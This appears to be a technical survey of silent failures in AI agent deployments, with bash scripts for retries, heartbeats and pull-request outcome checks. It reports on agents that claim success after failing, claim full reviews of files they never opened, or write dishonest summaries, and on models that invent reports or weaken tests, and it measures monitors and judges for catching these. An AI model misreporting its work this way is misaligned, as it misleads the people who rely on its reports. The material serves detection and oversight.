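A timeout or a dead process doesn't prove that an action failed, because the request may have arrived even though the reply did not. If the harness writes its log only after each action, it can't tell an action that never started from one that started but whose outcome is unknown.

Crewroom logs each tool call before running it. Joshi killed Crewroom four seconds into a 30-second command and then resumed the session. In all three runs, the log contained the call, and the harness sent the model a message that the outcome was unknown and that it should check before repeating the command. Log entries survive a killed process but might not survive a power cut, because Crewroom does not force them onto the disk.

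Checking whether an action succeeded can also mislead an agent if it checks too soon. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) includes a simulated tool for publishing posts to the social network Weibo, where a new post can take up to three minutes to appear in the list. An agent that checks after ten seconds may conclude that the post failed and publish it again. In one condition of the study, agents are instructed to allow for such delays, and to report the outcome as uncertain or ask a person if they cannot confirm it.

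Some services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request and ignore it. This works only if the retry uses the same key as the first attempt. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that crashes just after a bank transfer and restarts from a state saved before it. The model generates a new reference number, so the bank accepts the repeat as a second payment. Ordinary code should therefore create the key and save it before the first attempt. None of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed in *ACRFence* guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

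| Action in the nightly job | After a killed run |
|---|---|
| Read files or bug reports | Repeat |
| Run the tests | Repeat, once no old test process is running |
| Push a commit | Repeat with the same commit and branch |
| Open a pull request | Look for one from the same branch first |
| Post a comment | Look for the comment first |
| Send an email | Ask a person, unless the mail service has a record |

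The branch name can act as the key for the pull request. The wrapper would choose a name such as `nightly/2026-12-05` before the run, save it and pass it to every attempt that night. The agent would then open the pull request only through this script, which uses GitHub's command-line program `gh`:

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
# open-pr BRANCH TITLE BODY-FILE: open a pull request at most once
set -uo pipefail
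branch=$1; title=$2; body=$3
log=/srv/nightly/actions.log

find_pr() {
  timeout 1m gh pr list --head "$branch" --state all \
    --json number --jq '.[0].number // empty'
}

number=$(find_pr) || exit 1
if [ -z "$number" ]; then
  echo "$(date -u +%FT%TZ) starting: open-pr $branch" >> "$log" || exit 1
  timeout 2m gh pr create --head "$branch" --title "$title" \
    --body-file "$body" < /dev/null >&2
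  number=$(find_pr) || exit 1
fi
if [ -z "$number" ]; then
  echo "Outcome unknown: no pull request found for $branch" >&2
  exit 1
fi
echo "$(date -u +%FT%TZ) confirmed: open-pr $branch $number" >> "$log"
echo "$number"
```

The script looks for the pull request and ignores the exit status of `gh pr create`, because the command can time out after GitHub has created the pull request. If the log has a "starting" line with no "confirmed" line after it, the maintainer knows which action to check before restarting the job.

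## Case reports from agent systems in continuous use

Reports from systems in daily use cover some faults that nobody thought to cause in a test. In one of the most detailed reports, Wu analyses 22 incidents in a personal assistant that sends research digests and answers questions over WhatsApp and Discord. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and uses models from eight providers.

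Wu included an incident only if it reached production between 9 April and 2 June 2026, every automatic indicator showed success for some period during it, and it ended with a full written analysis. The record therefore excludes crashes that were obvious immediately and failures that nobody had noticed by June. The indicators wrongly showed success for between 13 hours and 60 days. Much longer periods were not possible because the assistant had been running for only about three months.

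### Five mechanisms

Wu first sorted the incidents by the job or file that failed, then dropped that scheme because the same mistake kept turning up in unrelated jobs. The final scheme sorts them by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | What happens | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Correct code meets an operating system that behaves differently | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled the monitoring script for seven days |
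| Wrong assumption | Code relies on a layout or format that production does not follow | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran in a fallback mode for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted error | A layer of software drops the error or its cause | 5 | Two days of "502: Bad Gateway" messages hid a spent quota |
| Fabrication | The system turns an error or stray text into a false account | 4 | A digest reported a "platform crisis" that never happened |
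| Missed step or blind diagnosis | Nobody carries out a set-up step, or a diagnostic tool fails unnoticed | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody scheduled it |

The 13-hour silence belongs to the last class. After handling an alert, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in a file it had named `HEARTBEAT.md`, a filename reserved by the runtime. If that file contained any text, the runtime instructed the model to answer with a fixed code word when nothing needed attention, and another component removed the code word from outgoing messages. As a result, users who wrote to the assistant got no reply.

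Wu also splits the causes of nearly every incident into a trigger that starts it, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that keeps people from noticing it. In a weekly review job, the trigger was a failed model call. The amplifier was the job's fallback to a simple text filter, which sent leftover headings as if they were the review. The concealer was a status file that always recorded a successful model call. Repairing only the trigger achieves little, because another model call will eventually fail. According to Wu, every recurrence in the record followed a repair that addressed only the trigger.

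The mechanisms are more useful than the counts, because Wu and Claude, the Anthropic model that helped build the assistant, assigned the classes and no independent rater checked them. Claude also helped write the incident analyses and drafted the paper. *Agent Mesh* (2026) draws on a log of 147 incidents from another system but gives no shares by category, on the grounds that the people who diagnosed the incidents would have to assign the categories.

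*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) shows roughly how much such labels can shift. It covers 118 agent failures, nearly all from six weeks in one person's repository of notes, scripts and job applications. A second coding pass, which did not see the first pass's labels, chose the same category for 72.6% of the failures. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.65. Both passes used language models, and the second worked from summaries written in the first, so two people working separately might have agreed less. If a quarter of Wu's 22 labels changed, the order of the classes could change too.

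### From a malformed character to a "platform crisis"

The best-documented fabrication began in a nightly job that looks for connections among about 290 notes. A first round of model calls extracts points of interest, and a later call combines them. One night it went wrong as follows:

1. Text scraped from the web contained a surrogate, which is half of a two-part character code and is invalid on its own.
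2. The program writing the request to the model hit an error at the surrogate and stopped, leaving the request cut off partway through.
3. The component that forwards requests to the models rejected it with HTTP status 400 and the message "Bad JSON".
4. A logging function printed this message on standard output. The script was collecting standard output as the extracted points, so it saved the error text in its cache as data.
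5. The later model call received error messages in place of points of interest, with an instruction to find patterns in them. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.
6. The job sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest, and no alarm went off.

Wu made several repairs, including removing invalid characters and adding instructions against invention to the prompts, but credits one redirection with breaking the chain. In simplified form, it looks like this:

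```bash
log() { echo "$1"; }       # before: the message joins the data
log() { echo "$1" >&2; }   # after: it goes to standard error

points=$(extract_points "$note")
```

The shell's `$(...)` collects only standard output, so after the change the error message can no longer enter `points`. The nightly job's `open-pr` script also uses `>&2`, so that its standard output contains only the pull request number.

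Even with the redirection, the script gets no points from that note, and a model told to find patterns in an empty list may invent some. The script should also check the exit status, for example with `points=$(extract_points "$note") || exit 1`. This works only if `extract_points` returns a non-zero status when its request fails.

A coding agent often has to read an error to fix it, so hiding all errors from the model would be a mistake. An error should reach the model labelled as one, for instance in a tool result that includes a non-zero exit status. In the fourth step above, the error text lost that label.

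Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", meaning that a system turns an internal error into fluent output that fits the context but is false. It is harder to notice than a plain silent failure, because a user may wonder why a digest did not arrive but has no reason to check one that arrives on time and reads well.

In another of the four incidents, the system saved an alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked about software architecture 36 minutes later, the model said it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to give a system program full access to the disk.

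A model can fabricate a report even when its input is correct. *The LLM-Generating Machine Underneath the Dining-Room Side-Table Hallucinates Again* (DeLong, 2026) describes a script that emails finished briefs every three hours. On one run, the script correctly printed "No new briefs to send", but the small local model whose only task was to report that result announced that a long brief had just been completed. The script had emailed that brief weeks before. Claude Opus 4.8, which DeLong used to read the run history, reported that the small model had embellished dozens of earlier reports too. DeLong notes that this account could also be wrong.

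As a fix, Claude suggested sending the script's output directly to the user instead of passing it through the model. The nightly wrapper already does this for most messages, because Bash writes them. The exception is the `reason` text in an email about an unfinished task. The agent writes that text, so the maintainer should read it as the agent's account of what happened that night.

### Jobs, checks and tools that did nothing

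Some of the failures involved no false text. In a blog post, Wu (2026) describes writing, testing and deploying a daily analysis job and listing it in the assistant's register of jobs, but nobody added the line that would make the scheduler run it. A pre-deployment check searched for only one of two possible warnings, and the program that edits the schedule reported success even though its own installation had failed. Because the job did not run, it produced no log that could have shown an error. It missed two runs, and the user noticed after 48 hours.

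Wu then added a program that compares the register with the actual schedule. After a week without differences, the program began adding missing entries automatically. A bug in this repair later put duplicate entries in the schedule three times, so Wu restricted the program to reporting differences.

In a second incident, the program that ran the assistant's safety checks looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran an empty string for each of these checks, got no error and recorded a pass.

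The 60-day silence came from a backup to an external disk that kept failing with a permission error. The cause, identified after six wrong explanations, was a macOS privacy rule that denied access to programs started by the scheduler. The same rule blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that was recorded as normal. The tools now save standard error separately and mark denied requests as denied, so the record distinguishes them from requests that found nothing.

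Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, report similar failures at IBM, where they built a memory system that gives an agent lessons from its past runs. Every request to one model failed with an HTTP 400 error because of one setting, and the harness discarded the error. The log looked normal, but every task ended after a single model call and counted as a failed attempt, so anyone who read only the scores would have blamed the model.

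In IBM's assistant CUGA, one route through the code never called the function that saves new memories, so the memory store kept its initial contents. No error appeared. A 50-task evaluation with this bug found no significant benefit from memory. After the bug was fixed, memory raised one model's completion rate from 87.8% to 93.2% on a different test, while another model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A team that trusted the first evaluation might have abandoned a useful feature.

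Jayaram and colleagues recommend checking that each task makes a minimum number of model calls, that long runs keep making progress and that the memory store grows. These checks are easy to run because they don't require judging the quality of the work. For the nightly job, the wrapper could count the tool calls in the event stream. If the agent reports that it couldn't reproduce any of the faults but it never ran a command, the wrapper should treat the run as failed.

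### How people found the failures

Wu roughly estimates that about 70% of failures were found by a person reading the output. Typically, the person noticed that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. The assistant's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks kept passing through most of the incidents. Wu now spends half an hour each week reading the output as a user would, and does no programming during that time.

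The estimate covers only failures that automatic checks missed. A fault that a test caught never became a silent incident, so the tests' share is close to zero by definition. Wu also acknowledges that the assistant may have had an unusually attentive operator. If nobody reads the output closely, the same failures might last longer.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, October 2026) reports an attempt to automate this reading. The program checks the assistant's messages against five fixed rules, each based on a past incident. If a rule matches, a language model judges the message and must quote its evidence word for word.

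Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left no message or other text for a program that checks for fabrications to read. On a small set of test messages, the program's rules caught all six fabrications of known kinds, missed all four of new kinds, and raised no false alarms on four sound messages. The program flagged nothing during 12 days of live use. Wu had committed in advance to treating such a result as no evidence of accuracy, and reported it that way. By default, the program's model reads a message only after a rule has matched, so it never reads a new kind of fabrication that matches no rule.

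A person therefore still needs to look for new kinds of failure. For the nightly job, the maintainer could choose one successful run each week and read its bug report, log and pull request together. Reading only the failed runs would miss cases where every automatic check was wrong.

### What past failures can prevent

Partway through the study, Wu went back over the first 15 incidents to see what the assistant's automatic audit could have done about each:

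| Question | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could the audit have caught it beforehand? | 0 of 15 | 0% |
| Could the audit have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| Would the checks added afterwards at least partly block a repeat? | 13 of 15 | 87% |

In 12 of the 15 cases, the audit had no relevant check. Wu concludes that audits stop old failures from returning but do not predict new ones.

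Both headline figures need careful interpretation. The record included an incident only if every indicator had stayed green, which would have excluded anything the audit had fully caught in time and made a result of 0% almost unavoidable. The 87% is the operators' own judgement and includes partial protection. It does not mean that 13 failures began to recur and were stopped.

Wu fixed a missing `import` line in one script, and two days later an automatic editing tool made the same mistake in eight others. Wu had recorded the lesson only by changing the first file. The record shows no recurrence of mistakes for which Wu added a check that searches the whole repository, although some of these checks had been in place for only a few weeks.

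Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found the same pattern in a system with a different operator. Each new check for out-of-date documentation stopped the error it targeted, but a different form appeared within one to nine days. The first check covered files that must change together, the second covered wrong counts of scripts, and the third covered the names of deleted scripts. In a small experiment, removing the check for wrong counts brought that error back in all three runs. With the check in place, neither of the two runs that finished the task had the error.

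A check written after an incident is worth having, but the next incident will probably look different. General signals, such as a missing status report, can reveal failures whose cause nobody anticipated.

### Independent alerts and heartbeats

An alert is useless if the fault that should trigger it also stops its delivery. The assistant's gateway, which carries its messages, was once down for nine hours while three alarms failed. A night-time filter silenced both notification channels, including the one for emergencies. A second program wrote a warning to a log but sent no alert. A restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu now sends gateway failure alerts through a channel that does not use the gateway.

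The alert's own settings can also be wrong. Wu's *When Your Governance System Starts Auditing Itself* describes three days of missing WhatsApp notifications that went unnoticed until a user complained. The scheduler had started three jobs without loading their environment variables, and the notifications went to a placeholder phone number. All 692 existing tests passed. A search then found 51 places where scripts discarded the error from a failed notification. The nightly job's `alert` program could fail in the same way, so the team should send a test email from a scheduled job, not only from a terminal.

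Even a correct alert program sends nothing if it never starts. The nightly wrapper's heartbeat covers that case, and *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes how one laboratory adopted the same method. An agent there manages a camera that photographs developing fruit flies. Someone working on an unrelated dashboard stopped a video service that the camera program depended on, and the experiment lost 51 hours of images before anyone noticed. The laboratory then separated image capture from the video service, added a check for stalls and set up regular messages whose absence signals a failure. In a later 26-day run, capture continued through eleven days when the agent was logged out.

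The nightly job's monitoring service runs on another machine so that it can still report a failure if the job's machine goes down. Wu lost a day of data when the Mac was shut down, because the assistant's monitor and the program that checked that monitor were both running on it. A missing heartbeat also reveals that nobody scheduled a job, provided the team has set the monitoring service to expect it.

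A heartbeat shows only that a job reached the step that sends it. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a program that checked every 60 seconds whether a concert had started. The server lacked time zone data, so the program skipped every concert and logged no error. A heartbeat sent at the start of each check would still have arrived every minute. The nightly wrapper avoids this problem by sending its heartbeat only after the pull request has passed the outcome check.

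If the team moves accurate `not_done` results from the failure email to a daily summary, the wrapper must also send the heartbeat on nights with those results, after saving them for the summary. Otherwise the monitoring service will raise an alarm at four o'clock whenever there is no bug to fix. The service should also send its alarms by a different route from `alert`, such as a text message, so that one broken mail account cannot block both.

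### Breaking a guard on purpose

Wu found the 67 empty checks through a deliberate test. For every new check, Wu requires someone to introduce the fault it should catch, confirm that the check reports the fault, and then undo the change. When one new check kept passing with the fault in place, Wu traced the problem to the program that ran the checks and found the other empty ones.

For the message-reading program, Wu also runs the test in reverse, switching off a rule and checking that the past fabrication it was written to catch now gets through. If the program still catches the fabrication without the rule, the rule may be useless.

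The message-reading program warranted the same suspicion, and Wu lists ten silent failures in it. It once read only the beginning of a long message and reported that the message had been cut off. Its start-up script also never loaded the file containing the setting that would let its findings trigger alerts, so changing the setting would have had no effect. Wu discovered this by checking the setting before using it.

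Tests should also confirm that a guard lets good work through. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate that Meiklejohn built to slow down AI agents' changes to a live app. The gate missed every real bug and blocked a rollback during an outage, so Meiklejohn had to restore an earlier version directly through the hosting service. In one incident in *Agent Mesh*, an agent spent 107 turns without getting any change accepted. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's guard against destructive commands blocked a harmless edit that quoted one, but missed `git reset --hard` when another option came between `git` and `reset`.

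For the nightly job, the guard that matters most is `check-pr`. The team already gives it a pull request without the fix after each harness update. To test it every week, and with good work as well as bad, the team can keep two pull requests open as permanent examples, one with a working fix and one that makes the same change without it, and run this script:

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
# test-check: confirm that check-pr still tells good from bad
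set -uo pipefail
base=/srv/nightly
good=101    # contains the fix
bad=102     # the same change without the fix
since=2026-01-01T00:00:00Z

if ! timeout 20m "$base/check-pr" "$good" "$since"; then
  "$base/alert" "check-pr rejected the good example"
  exit 1
fi
if timeout 20m "$base/check-pr" "$bad" "$since"; then
  "$base/alert" "check-pr accepted the bad example"
  exit 1
fi
```

`since` is set to an early date so that `check-pr` doesn't reject the examples for being too old. The script needs both examples because `check-pr` will reject every pull request if the hosting service credential expires, and a test with only the bad example would still pass. This weekly job can also fail to start, so it needs its own heartbeat.

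## Analyses of run records: agents that report success after failing

Researchers can measure how often agents report success after failing by comparing each agent's claim with the result. This requires many runs in which code tested the final state.

### How often failing agents claim success

Advani used two sets of such runs. The larger has 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The runs come from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark compares the state at the end of each run with the one the task called for, and 1,730 runs failed this test.

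Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. He counted a run as a false success if the message included a phrase such as "successfully" or "all set", and as an honest failure if it included a phrase such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. He classed runs that met both criteria or neither as ambiguous.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
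|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. False successes made up about 10% of all runs in airline and retail combined, and 0.4% in telecom. Sorting by wording is crude, because an agent may truthfully report one change and leave out another that it never made. However, a person who checked 100 of the runs labeled false successes agreed with 92 of the labels.

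The rate also varied widely by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but when it falsely reported success, it tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The second set comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated personal apps such as email, payments and music. The agent writes `success` or `fail` in a status field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent wrote `success`. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

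Advani excluded two of the four AppWorld agent designs because they never wrote `fail`, whatever the outcome. A team that adds a status field to its own job should therefore test its agent on a task that cannot succeed, to confirm that it sometimes reports a status other than success.

### Why telecom may differ

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has some control and can check the result, for instance by seeing whether the phone has a connection. If the agent claims success too early, the customer may say that the phone still doesn't work, and the agent can then continue or admit that it can't solve the problem.

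That would explain the low rate, but Advani presents it only as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the data and has just 15 false successes. Its tasks also differ in other ways. Troubleshooting a phone may give an agent more reason to transfer the customer to a human, which counts as an honest failure. To establish the cause, researchers would need to run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result.

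The nightly job has no customer, but a program can play a similar part, as the `push-branch` script already does for one action.

### Model judges and word counts

Many teams monitor agents with a judge, a second model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with five prompts.

The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even when Advani supplied the full task specification.

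Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. This fits Advani's explanation that judges treat confident wording as evidence of success. Judges also rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than runs in which it claimed success, although all of these runs had failed.

A much simpler program did better. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to the less common ones, and learns from labelled runs which words and pairs go with false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

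Advani also estimated the share of false successes a team would find by reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs. The result was 72% with the classifier and 13% with the best judge, but this comparison is biased against the judge. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect monitor that flagged 10% of the judge's runs could find only about 22% of the false successes among them. AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are, so it gives a better comparison: 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge.

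The AppWorld results, 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for the classifier, are also less informative than they look because every run in that set had failed. A judge that correctly rated every run as a failure would score 0.5. The classifier learned to predict which failing agents would report failure, which the status field already records, so its score does not show that it can find failed runs among successful ones.

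### Why word counts did worse in another test

In *RECEIPT*, Yang and colleagues tried the same kind of classifier on agents whose commands had prompted for input and received none. When it flagged 10% of runs, it found only 6 of 34 false successes, compared with the 3 or 4 expected from flagging the same number at random.

One likely reason is that these records contain less evidence. On tau2-bench, the classifier did almost as well when Advani removed the closing message, so other parts of the record also distinguished false successes. In *RECEIPT*, a command that skipped its action could return 0 like a successful one. Every agent was also told to end with a standard status line, so the closing words revealed less.

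The amount and variety of training data probably mattered too. Advani had 616 false successes, and even the unseen tasks involved the same companies and tools as the training tasks. When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell below 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to about 0.8. If the nightly job had one false success every two weeks, the team would need about two years to collect 50.

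*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang et al.) tested a newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, on the narrower question of whether an agent's report contains false or unsupported claims. When the judge compared each claim with the record of the agent's work, using a list of common reporting errors, it found 87% of these claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. Asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

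These results are consistent with Advani's because the judges assessed different things. Advani's had to decide whether a task had succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra had to decide whether the record supported a claim. If the record is misleading, as when `rm -i` skips a file and returns 0, a judge that carefully compares the claim with the record can still approve a false claim.

### Figures for newer models

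Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve models on five long review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The results for five of the models were:

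| Model | Runs with unopened files | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |

Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Requiring the main agent to delegate work to subagents increased the number of files opened, but most reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

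These rates are probably higher than a team would see on ordinary tasks, because Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Unlike Advani, they compared the agent's report with its own record and did not test whether the final state was correct.

Newer models may be more honest about failures they have already seen. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that when models had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time and Claude Fable 5 4.6% of the time. If these second-hand figures are right, Fable 5 rarely hides a failing test it has seen, yet it often does not disclose that it left files unread.

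Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports from real coding sessions. A report can contain a mistake about work that the agent did finish, so this figure is not a rate of false success. In one case, an agent created four new to-do files as intended but reported a total of 14 when there were 10.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, compared agents' final reports with the run records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, but it supports checking every `done` from the nightly agent and usually believing `not_done`.

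### Work that passes its tests and is still wrong

An outcome check can report a false success if it tests too little. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks and obtained 1,030 usable records. They first checked that the code was valid and passed the available functional tests. They then ran a security scanner and a scoring program on the code that passed, and reviewed the suspicious cases by hand.

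In 170 records, the code passed the functional tests but contained a security weakness. One task required a safe replacement for code that built a shell command from outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

In about 31% of the 170 cases, the agent introduced a weakness, often in a configuration file. Some frameworks included a second agent as a reviewer, but it rarely caught the problem in the confirmed cases.

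Bai and colleagues chose the tasks for their security risks and used only GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, so 170 in 1,030 is not an estimate of how often current agents write insecure code. The study does show that code can pass its functional tests and still fail to achieve the task's purpose.

### An outcome check for the nightly job

The nightly task is to fix a fault that an existing test detects, so the check should confirm that the pull request makes at least one failing test pass without breaking any others. This version of `check-pr` assumes that `git` and `gh` can read the repository and that the tests are in a directory named `test`. It uses another of the team's programs, `run-tests`, to run the tests in a container with no credentials or network access. `run-tests` prints the name of each test that passes and returns a non-zero status if the suite cannot run.

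```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
# check-pr NUMBER SINCE: test what the pull request delivers
set -euo pipefail
number=$1; since=$2
repo=team/app
work=$(mktemp -d)
trap 'rm -rf "$work"' EXIT
fail() { echo "$1" >&2; exit 1; }

# 1. Find the commit that the pull request contains now.
gh pr view "$number" --repo "$repo" \
  --json state,createdAt,baseRefName,headRefOid > "$work/pr.json"
jq -e --arg since "$since" '.state == "OPEN"
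  and .baseRefName == "main" and .createdAt >= $since' \
  "$work/pr.json" > /dev/null || fail "closed, too old or wrong target"
new=$(jq -r .headRefOid "$work/pr.json")

# 2. Unpack that commit and the one it started from.
gh repo clone "$repo" "$work/git" -- --quiet
cd "$work/git"
git fetch --quiet origin "refs/pull/$number/head"
old=$(git merge-base origin/main "$new")
mkdir "$work/old" "$work/new"
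git archive "$old" | tar -x -C "$work/old"
git archive "$new" | tar -x -C "$work/new"

# 3. Restore the original tests.
git diff --quiet "$old" "$new" -- package.json package-lock.json \
  || fail "package settings changed; a person should look"
rm -rf "$work/new/test"
cp -R "$work/old/test" "$work/new/test"

# 4. Compare the tests that pass before and after the change.
/srv/nightly/run-tests "$work/old" | sort > "$work/before"
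/srv/nightly/run-tests "$work/new" | sort > "$work/after"
[ -z "$(comm -23 "$work/before" "$work/after")" ] \
  || fail "a test that used to pass now fails"
[ -n "$(comm -13 "$work/before" "$work/after")" ] \
  || fail "no failing test has been fixed"
```

The first step catches a mistake that Yang and colleagues found in a real session. An agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR". It had pushed the fix to the right branch, but the pull request had merged more than an hour earlier. If the job restarts after a crash, the wrapper should pass the first attempt's start time, or this step will reject a pull request the agent opened before the crash.

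In the second step, the script tests the delivered version. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. This step would also expose the push to the wrong repository, because the commit in the pull request would lack the fix.

The third step prevents the agent from passing by weakening a test. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, looked for this in 504 steps of work. It found no markers added to skip a test, and no case where an agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. Tampering may therefore be rare, but restoring the tests takes only two lines.

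### What the check would miss

The check can approve a fix that works only for the inputs in the tests. It can also approve a pull request that fixes nothing if a test fails at random on the old code and passes on the new code. To reduce this second risk, the script could run the suite three times on each version and count a test as fixed only if it fails every time on the old code and passes every time on the new code. A test that fails at random could still produce that pattern, but much less often.

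Security weaknesses need a separate check. The team could run a security scanner on both versions and reject the pull request if the new one has additional serious warnings. The scan should cover every changed file, including configuration files. Scanners miss weaknesses and raise false alarms, so a maintainer should still review the change before merging it.

The check will also reject some good work. If a bug report describes a fault that no existing test detects, the agent may fix it and add a suitable test, but the script discards that test and reports no fix. In these cases, the team could run the agent's new test on both the old and new code. If the test fails on the old code and passes on the new, that is some evidence of a fix, but a person should still read the test because the agent chose what it checks.

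A pull request can also pass the tests with a false description, such as a wrong explanation of the fault. The maintainer may rely on that description when reviewing the change or fixing a related fault later. A judge that compares each claim in the description with the run record could flag doubtful ones for the maintainer, but its approval should not replace the tests.

Some jobs have no final state that a script can test. For a daily summary of new bug reports, a program can at least compare the list of reports with those the agent opened and mark the run as failed if any are missing. It should also confirm that the agent received each report in full. Smyth and colleagues found that agents had read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs in which they opened every file.

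## Experiments with wrong or incomplete tool results

An outcome check such as `check-pr` tests what the agent delivered, not the information the agent worked from. If the bug tracker returns only half of the new reports, the agent may fix a minor fault, miss a serious one and still pass the check. The harness can reduce this risk by preparing tool results carefully before the model reads them and by testing whether a result answers the request.

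### Keeping errors visible

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only through a tool, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value the result did not support or invented a reason for declining. Under a typical operator's prompt, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate was zero when the result had the status `error`, and 45.3% when it had the status `ok` and contained `[REDACTED]` in place of the value.

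A harness should therefore pass on both the error status and its cause, because "permission denied" and "timed out" call for different next steps. Harnesses have no common format for reporting errors. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists many ways a failed call can begin, including "File not found:", a Python traceback and a JSON object with an `error` field. A program that searches for the word "error" would also flag a successful result containing `"error": null`. It is safer for the harness to set one status field itself, using the exit status or HTTP code it received.

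Sethi and colleagues also told the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. This cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. But every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the test cannot show whether the instruction makes models reject good results.

Clear errors are less effective in longer tasks. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on multi-step tasks with real files and databases. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents reported failure in 78.1% of runs but gave a wrong answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned partial but plausible data, wrong answers rose to 38.3%. In one case, an agent received half the rows it needed and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750.

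Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that looks for the answer's values in the tool results and recalculates totals. Wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs with faults. The monitor also used a stronger model to supervise the agent, so the code checks may not account for the whole drop. Recalculating the total would not catch the revenue error, because 32,000 is the correct sum of the rows that arrived.

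### Shortening long results

Cutting a tool result at a fixed number of characters can remove information the agent needs. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured this in an agent that diagnoses faults from Linux kernel traces. The harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, and every cut left invalid JSON. Among the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while another list later in the text reached it in only 4.7%. The largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window, so the model had room for more.

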